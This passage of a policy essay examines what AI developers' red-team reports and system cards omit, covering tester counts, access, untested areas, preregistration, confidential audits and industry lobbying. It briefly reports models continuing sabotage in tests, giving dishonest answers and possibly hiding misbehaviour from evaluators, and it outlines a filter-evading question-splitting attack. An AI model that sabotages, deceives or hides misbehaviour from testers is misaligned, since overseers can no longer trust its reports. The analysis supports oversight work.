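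Many inconsistencies also remain despite registration. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the journal article and the registry in 74% of the large late-stage trials they examined from leading journals. Some of these may be minor, but nobody could have counted them without the registry. DeVito and colleagues likewise needed a list of the trials that should have reported to calculate that 36% were missing. There seems to be no public list of red-team exercises, so outsiders can't work out what share of them developers leave unpublished.

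### A null result in first place

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) applied these norms to an AI safety question. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus.

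Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and they reported this result first.

The researchers could have chosen a more striking main result. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 19%. They reported the cell result as secondary. They also combined all the tasks in an analysis devised after the trial, which they labelled post hoc. It estimated that AI made success on a typical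 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A developer could be just as tempted to overinterpret the null result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, and it concerns models from mid-2025.

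The paper also includes details that system cards often lack. A flow diagram accounts for all 153 people, including the 25 who left or missed too many sessions. The researchers disclose that they cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial but before they knew which participants had used AI. They name their funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models in the trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

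### A flow diagram for attacks

Red teams could copy the flow diagram almost directly. Suppose the testers in the invented chatbot exercise had dropped some attempts, leaving 6,000. The table gives invented figures for the earlier stages.

| Stage | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attempts | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Not run, for lack of time | 300 | 300 |
| Excluded because the testing tool failed | 150 | 50 |
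| Excluded because graders disagreed about the reply | 50 | 150 |
| Analysed | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Successful | 280 | 20 |

The success rate for biology is 1% (20 of 2,000 replies), but it would be 7.9% (170 of 2,150) if all 150 disputed replies were dangerous. The exclusions matter more than the successes, and readers could not see this in a report that gave only the 20 and the 2,000. OpenAI's count of "valid" attempts on its "dots" agents needs the same kind of breakdown.

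A developer could declare the scope of its red-team exercise beforehand, including the risk areas, the version of the model, the definition of a successful attack and the planned number of attempts. It would then report the result for every area, including those where the testers found nothing or ran out of time.

### Proposals to preregister AI tests

Several recent papers apply registration to AI experiments and fixed tests, but not to red teaming. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences ask researchers whether they registered a study in advance and, if not, why. It also recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried, because reporting only the best of 50 prompts misleads readers much as switching outcomes does. The checklist from Ghosh and colleagues covers whether a test's creators publicly registered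 its scope, access level and rules for choosing tasks before they built it.

Researchers can register a test before the model to be tested is released. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the team tried its method on 14 existing models, then registered the full protocol on 25 March. The main test used the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, so the team could not have adjusted the protocol to suit that model's answers. A red team could also fix its attacks and scoring rules before a developer finishes its next model. An outside group should keep the attacks, since the developer could otherwise train the model to resist them.

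A public plan would reveal the attacks to everyone, including the developer. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes computing a digital fingerprint of the registered file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Outside testers could keep their attacks private by publishing only the fingerprint and later showing the file to a regulator, who could confirm that it was the original. Testers could still cheat by registering ten plans and revealing the most convenient one, so a registry would need to record how many plans each group had filed.

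### Open-ended search and dangerous details

A plan that specified every attack in advance would prevent red-teamers from finding problems nobody had expected. CONSORT's separation of planned and later analyses is a good compromise. A red-team report could give success rates for the planned attacks and, in a separate part, describe what the testers found by exploring.

Exploratory findings deserve more weight in red teaming than in medicine. When a drug unexpectedly seems to help left-handed patients, the most likely explanation is chance, whereas an unplanned attack that gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon shows a real weakness, however many other attacks failed first. But for claims of safety or comparisons of success rates, choosing the analysis after seeing the results is as misleading as it is in a drug trial.

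CONSORT also asks researchers to describe a treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it, and to explain how others can get the data. Giving that much detail about a successful attack on a model's biology safeguards would mean publishing the attack. Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publication and approve it. An AI developer could do the same, and give the sensitive parts to a regulator in confidence, as banks do with their test findings.

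The one-year deadline would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, so a report on that schedule would describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

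## Which fields are left out, and why

AI developers seldom publish details equivalent to a penetration tester's list of untested systems or a medical researcher's account of the people who dropped out of a trial. The table compares what rules and guidance ask for with what developers' public reports usually contain, and lists the main exceptions.

| Field | Do rules and guidance ask for it? | Do developers' public reports include it? | Exceptions |
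|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | In part. The EU's Code asks for details in confidence; three US states ask only how far third parties took part | Usually incomplete: some organisations' names, few headcounts, almost no hours or pay | Headcounts are public for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not for GPT-6 Astra |
| Access | Rarely. The EU's Code does, in confidence | Usually empty in older reports; newer ones often identify the version but seldom the time allowed | METR and AISI usually describe the version and the safeguards |
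| Methods | Usually | Usually filled in outline, with little on elicitation | Google's April 2025 card mentioned manual and automated attacks and gave no detail |
| Findings | Usually, often as a summary | Usually filled | The same Google card left out all red-team results |
| Severity | For whole risks, not for individual findings | Usually empty | OpenAI described how it graded jailbreaks of Astra; penetration testers grade every weakness |
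| Mitigations and residual risk | Usually | Usually incomplete: lists of safeguards, few results before and after them | Anthropic tested its cybersecurity safeguards separately from the model's abilities |
| Not tested | Almost never | Usually empty | xAI explained why it had not tested Grok 4 on nuclear weapons; AISI publishes long lists of limits |

What developers publish partly matches what the rules cover. Most rules cover methods and findings, which developers usually fill in, and hardly any call for a list of untested areas. But most rules also cover mitigations, which developers usually describe incompletely. Developers could have several reasons for leaving details out, and each would produce different gaps.

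### Dangerous details

Danger explains well why reports leave out attack text, but not why they leave out tester hours. If it were the main reason for omissions, developers would withhold working prompts, unfixed weaknesses and perhaps a few sensitive untested areas. They would still publish the number of testers, their hours and pay, and how the company chose them, because nobody can attack a model with those facts. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers also treat participants' expertise as suitable for the public.

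The risk of helping attackers doesn't explain some of the missing results. Anthropic's June 2026 card has no result for Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, although the share of harmful requests that the classifiers blocked would tell an attacker very little about how to get past them. A more likely reason is that Anthropic wrote the biology chapter mainly to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, which depends on what the model can do without safeguards.

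A developer that withholds information because it is dangerous can say so, and an omission explained this way is much better evidence of caution than an unexplained one.

### Shortage of time

If developers left details out because they were in a hurry, their reports should become more complete in the weeks after release. This partly fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google added to its reports between April and June 2025. But Google didn't name its outside testers until August, and haste can't explain a four-month delay in listing four names.

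OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra twice in the 26 days after publishing it but still didn't state how many people had tried to jailbreak the model. xAI published its Grok 4 card 42 days late and didn't include any tester numbers either.

The most direct evidence on lack of time as a reason for omissions comes from the interviews in *Audit Cards*. The researchers interviewed ten experts for about half an hour each, then excluded two who had spoken off the record because they couldn't confirm the attributions before publication. Most of the other eight worked for outside evaluators or studied evaluation policy. Only one is identified as an employee of a "scaling lab", a company that trains the largest models. This person cited lack of time as a reason reports include little about how evaluators were selected and trained.

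One person's remark is weak evidence about a whole industry, and the interview guide for report writers listed the missing fields before asking why they were missing. But the same person also said that time and other resources are often hard to measure when testing is chaotic, which helps to explain why some gaps last.

A developer can look up some details at any point, such as how many people it hired, what their contracts said and which version they tested. Others have to be recorded during the test, such as the hours people worked and the attacks that failed. A rushed team that kept no log can't list its failed attacks three months later, though the developer may be able to recover the hours. If it paid outside testers by the hour, it can add up their invoices, but if it paid a fixed fee, it would have to ask the testing firm.

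Lack of time reasonably explains why a report omits testing hours that nobody logged, but it doesn't explain well why headcounts, names and payment terms are still missing after the release.

Time pressure also affects the testing itself. Three of the eight interviewees described a tension between the testing schedule and commercial pressure to develop and release models quickly. Apollo Research's three days with Astra may be an example. A short test gives the developer less to report, but readers have more need to know its length so that they can interpret a low rate of misbehaviour. Four interviewees thought that evaluators would welcome standard timeframes. The researchers argue that, until a law sets such timeframes, the industry can develop a standard only if evaluators report how long they had.

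### Readers who already know the testers

The scaling-lab employee's other explanation was that some people believe technical details are enough to show how good an evaluation is. If that is why fields are left out, we would expect reports to describe methods and computing in detail but include little about the people involved. OpenAI roughly did this for Astra, estimating 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its automated testing but not giving the number of human testers.

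Other interviewees' remarks help explain the belief. Three said people in the field judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. Two said policymakers tend to read the reports at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. Someone writing mainly for other evaluators, who know what METR or Apollo Research does, may see no point in describing those organisations' qualifications.

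But this doesn't explain why technical details are also missing. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three 2025 cards they marked gave a full account of elicitation, which technical readers would most want. Readers also can't judge the four organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra by reputation, because OpenAI doesn't name them.

The belief is also mistaken, at least about red teaming, because one team might find a dangerous weakness that another missed even if their cards described the same tools and access.

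### Trade secrets

Developers protecting trade secrets would probably leave out their elicitation methods, filter designs and computing budgets, because a competitor could learn something from them. A competitor would learn little from knowing that 30 people had each tested a model for 25 hours. Trade secrecy could explain the thin accounts of elicitation, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published its GPU-hours and left out the number of people.

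In two papers sent to the German economics ministry in 2025, Microsoft gave examples of what it considers secret. The papers, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, are about drafts of the EU's Code of Practice. Neither names its author, but *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent them on 10 February and 8 April.

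Microsoft's examples of trade secrets include the ways a model's architecture departs from standard designs, the steps in its training, and its methods for generating artificial training data, but not the number, expertise or hours of testers. This is limited evidence, because Microsoft was discussing the technical documentation that the Code would require for all general-purpose models, not red-team reports. On outside testers, it mentioned confidentiality only as one of the usual restrictions on their access.

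Google raised a similar concern when it signed the final Code in July 2025, warning that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could slow AI development in Europe (Stieffatre, *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*). The Code already lets signatories remove such information from their public summaries.

### No duty and no agreed format

When nobody requires a field or agrees on how to fill it in, each team decides for itself, so even reports from the same company are likely to vary. For example, *Audit Cards* gave very different scores to two Google DeepMind documents from the same month. Companies can follow a format when they have one, as IBM did with the transparency index's example answers.

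OpenAI's headcounts are harder to explain this way. It published one for GPT-4o in 2024, when no US state required any such disclosure, but none for Astra in 2026, when California's reporting law was in force. Part of the reason may be that naming the organisations is probably enough to comply with that law. OpenAI may also rely more on specialist firms than it did in 2024, and a firm may not tell its client how many people it assigned.

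Companies have also opposed some of the requirements that would produce the information for these fields. The second draft of the Code expected developers to give external evaluators, on request, sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected that this would "go far beyond the still-evolving norms". Under those norms, Microsoft said, select assessors get access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise other methods, such as bug bounties and outside research after release.

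Two months later, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked for external assessment to be optional. It argued that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that few outsiders are qualified to assess systemic risks, and that nobody has settled how to tell whether an external test is valid. It proposed that the Code encourage external assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks that the company lacked the expertise to assess, and the company could find qualified assessors.

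The claimed shortage of assessors is credible. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author favours much more outside scrutiny, also treats the small number of qualified organisations as an urgent problem. The argument that mandatory external assessment has no "clear value" is weaker, because outside testers have found important problems, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

The final Code still requires external evaluation, with two exceptions that resemble two of Microsoft's conditions. A company can't skip it just because it has enough experts of its own. Microsoft's papers may have had little to do with this outcome, since other companies were lobbying too. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* covers a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. In the report, they accused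 large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code.

Microsoft objected to rules on what companies must provide to evaluators, not to publishing what evaluators received. A company could oppose a rule giving outsiders 20 days with a model and still disclose that the outsiders had three. Some of Microsoft's arguments support more disclosure. If norms on access are still developing, the industry needs to know how much access evaluators get. Microsoft also opposed listing credentials such as a PhD, because nobody has shown which credentials make a good evaluator. That is a sensible objection to a fixed requirement, but it gives readers more reason to want a description of the testers.

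In the same paper, Microsoft asked the EU to limit multilingual tests to the languages a developer claims to support. It acknowledged that even for those languages, developers lack good tools for measuring systemic risks at scale. This acknowledgment appears in a German lobbying register, where a company choosing a model for Spanish-speaking customers is unlikely to look. A similar statement, with the languages listed, would be useful in a red-team report's account of what nobody tested.

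### Legal risk and embarrassment

A precise statement is more likely to turn out false than a vague one. A regulator can check the claim that "twelve specialists tested the model for three weeks" but has almost nothing to check in "outside experts tested the model." The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 depended on specific wording in the company's framework, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend saying less.

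But the newer laws that could punish a mistake can't have caused these omissions, which were common before those laws existed. The reports in the *Audit Cards* sample date from 2023 to early 2025, before California's reporting law and the EU's duties for these models took effect. Companies could already have faced ordinary lawsuits over misleading claims, and the newer laws may make the omissions harder to reverse.

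If embarrassment were the reason, the omissions would be more selective, with companies publishing flattering numbers and leaving out the others. OpenAI's appendix on its "dots" agents seems to fit this pattern, because it gives totals for the automated attacks, which all failed, but not for the human testers, who found weaknesses.

Differences in record-keeping probably explain more of the missing human totals than a wish to hide embarrassing numbers does. A program records every attempt automatically, while a person has to take notes. Companies have also published unflattering automated results, which they would have left out if they hid every embarrassing number. xAI published its coding model's high rate of dishonest answers, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes continued sabotage in AISI's tests.

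Embarrassment may still affect how companies summarise outsiders' work. OpenAI's summary of METR's report on Sol, for example, left out all three of METR's estimates, although OpenAI could reasonably reply that METR didn't trust them either. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding, so outsiders usually can't settle such cases.

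The *Audit Cards* interviews are little help in judging whether legal risk or embarrassment explains the omissions. The paper's account of the interviews mentions neither, but people rarely volunteer those motives.

### Agreements with testers

Confidentiality agreements are probably not the main reason for these gaps. They could stop a developer from describing the outsiders it hired, but not from reporting how many of its own staff tested the model. OpenAI's Astra card gives no headcount for the internal testers who searched for jailbreaks, and xAI's Grok 4 card gives no tester numbers of any kind.

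Agreements probably matter more for what outside evaluators can publish. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators who get non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms seldom become public. Developers can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Readers know that OpenAI had the right to review METR's Sol report only because METR chose to disclose this.

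Two of the interviewees in *Audit Cards* also pointed out that developers give outsiders access voluntarily. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer might not be invited back, and this could influence what it reports even if no contract restricts it. This may be one reason all seven outside reports in the *Audit Cards* sample scored zero for information on how testers were chosen and paid.

The *Audit Cards* checklist asks evaluators to disclose contractual limits such as non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator may be unable to publish the terms but could often state that restrictions exist and whether the developer reviewed the report. It could negotiate permission to do so before testing, when it has more bargaining power than afterward.

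### The developers' defence

Developers have a reasonable case for publishing less. Fuller reports can help attackers, readers can misunderstand them, and a company that admits its problems may look worse than one that says nothing.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers holds for the dangerous details discussed above and for full accounts of how testers got past a filter. It doesn't hold for the severity grades of fixed findings, because the grades contain no technique to copy.

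The argument that published figures could be misread is stronger than it first appears. METR's estimates for Sol varied so widely that a headline quoting any one of them would mislead. Microsoft warned in its papers on the Code that figures such as those for computing use can be misinterpreted when companies have no standard way to measure them. Tester hours have the same problem, because one company might count time spent reading instructions and another might not.

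Microsoft also opposed a separate risk assessment that developers would have had to submit four weeks after notifying the EU of a model, in most cases before they finished training it. Microsoft argued that the result would be premature and misleading. That is a good reason to date a report, name the model version and perhaps wait for the final tests, but not to leave fields empty at release.

Omissions also mislead readers. For example, OpenAI's system card for o3 didn't discuss the effect of using an easier virology test. Developers would prevent much more misreading by defining what counts as an hour or a successful attack than by withholding the figures.

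Some evidence supports the argument that developers are penalised for candour. In its index, the Future of Life Institute criticised the timing of OpenAI's outside tests, though no other company had disclosed the timing of its own. xAI's critics used a figure from xAI's own card against it. But the penalty for OpenAI was modest, and it still ranked first for risk assessment.

The unfairness arises because only some companies disclose. If every large developer had to publish tester hours and untested areas, no company would be alone in admitting a short test, and any that published nothing would stand out. The unfairness is therefore a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weak one against a rule that applies to everyone.

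More reporting also leaves evaluators less time for testing. *Audit Cards* acknowledges that evaluators already work with limited resources and that thorough reporting could be a burden for small organisations or in urgent evaluations. Reporting a handful of facts about people, access and hours should take little time if the team records them as it works. Reporting on all 28 STREAM criteria for every test would take much longer.

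### Private audits with public conclusions

*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by Miles Brundage, argues that even very good public reports would not be enough, because many important details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and because the public has good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. It proposes giving independent auditors deep and secure access to non-public information so they can check companies' claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

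Each audit report would follow the same structure, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text, and the public a summary or redacted version. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and his co-authors note that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers.

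In the invented chatbot exercise, an auditor could read the transcripts of the question-splitting attack and check that 5 of 100 repeat attempts got past the filter. It could then publish its conclusion that both critical findings remained in the model, behind a filter that sometimes failed. This would show the public that the developer's claim to have "addressed most of the issues" was incomplete, without revealing the technique to attackers.

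The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The paper considers this the best of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper acknowledges that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

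Auditors' conclusions could go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes its models. *Audit Cards* therefore recommends that reports state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions no longer hold. None of the 20 reports it covers did so.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and his co-authors call for standard contracts, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want research into other ways of paying for audits. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including Apollo Research and METR, so they have an interest in the proposal.

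METR argues that a traditional test before release can't show whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour. If METR is right, even a system card with all seven fields complete would leave out some of the most important evidence, such as how the company monitors models that its own staff use and what that monitoring has caught.

The public would still need information about testers if audits were private. Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide whether to trust the auditors, so they need to know who the auditors were, who paid them, how long they had and what the company let them see. System cards now leave out most of these details, and if audit summaries did too, the public would have as little evidence for trusting the auditors as for trusting the company.
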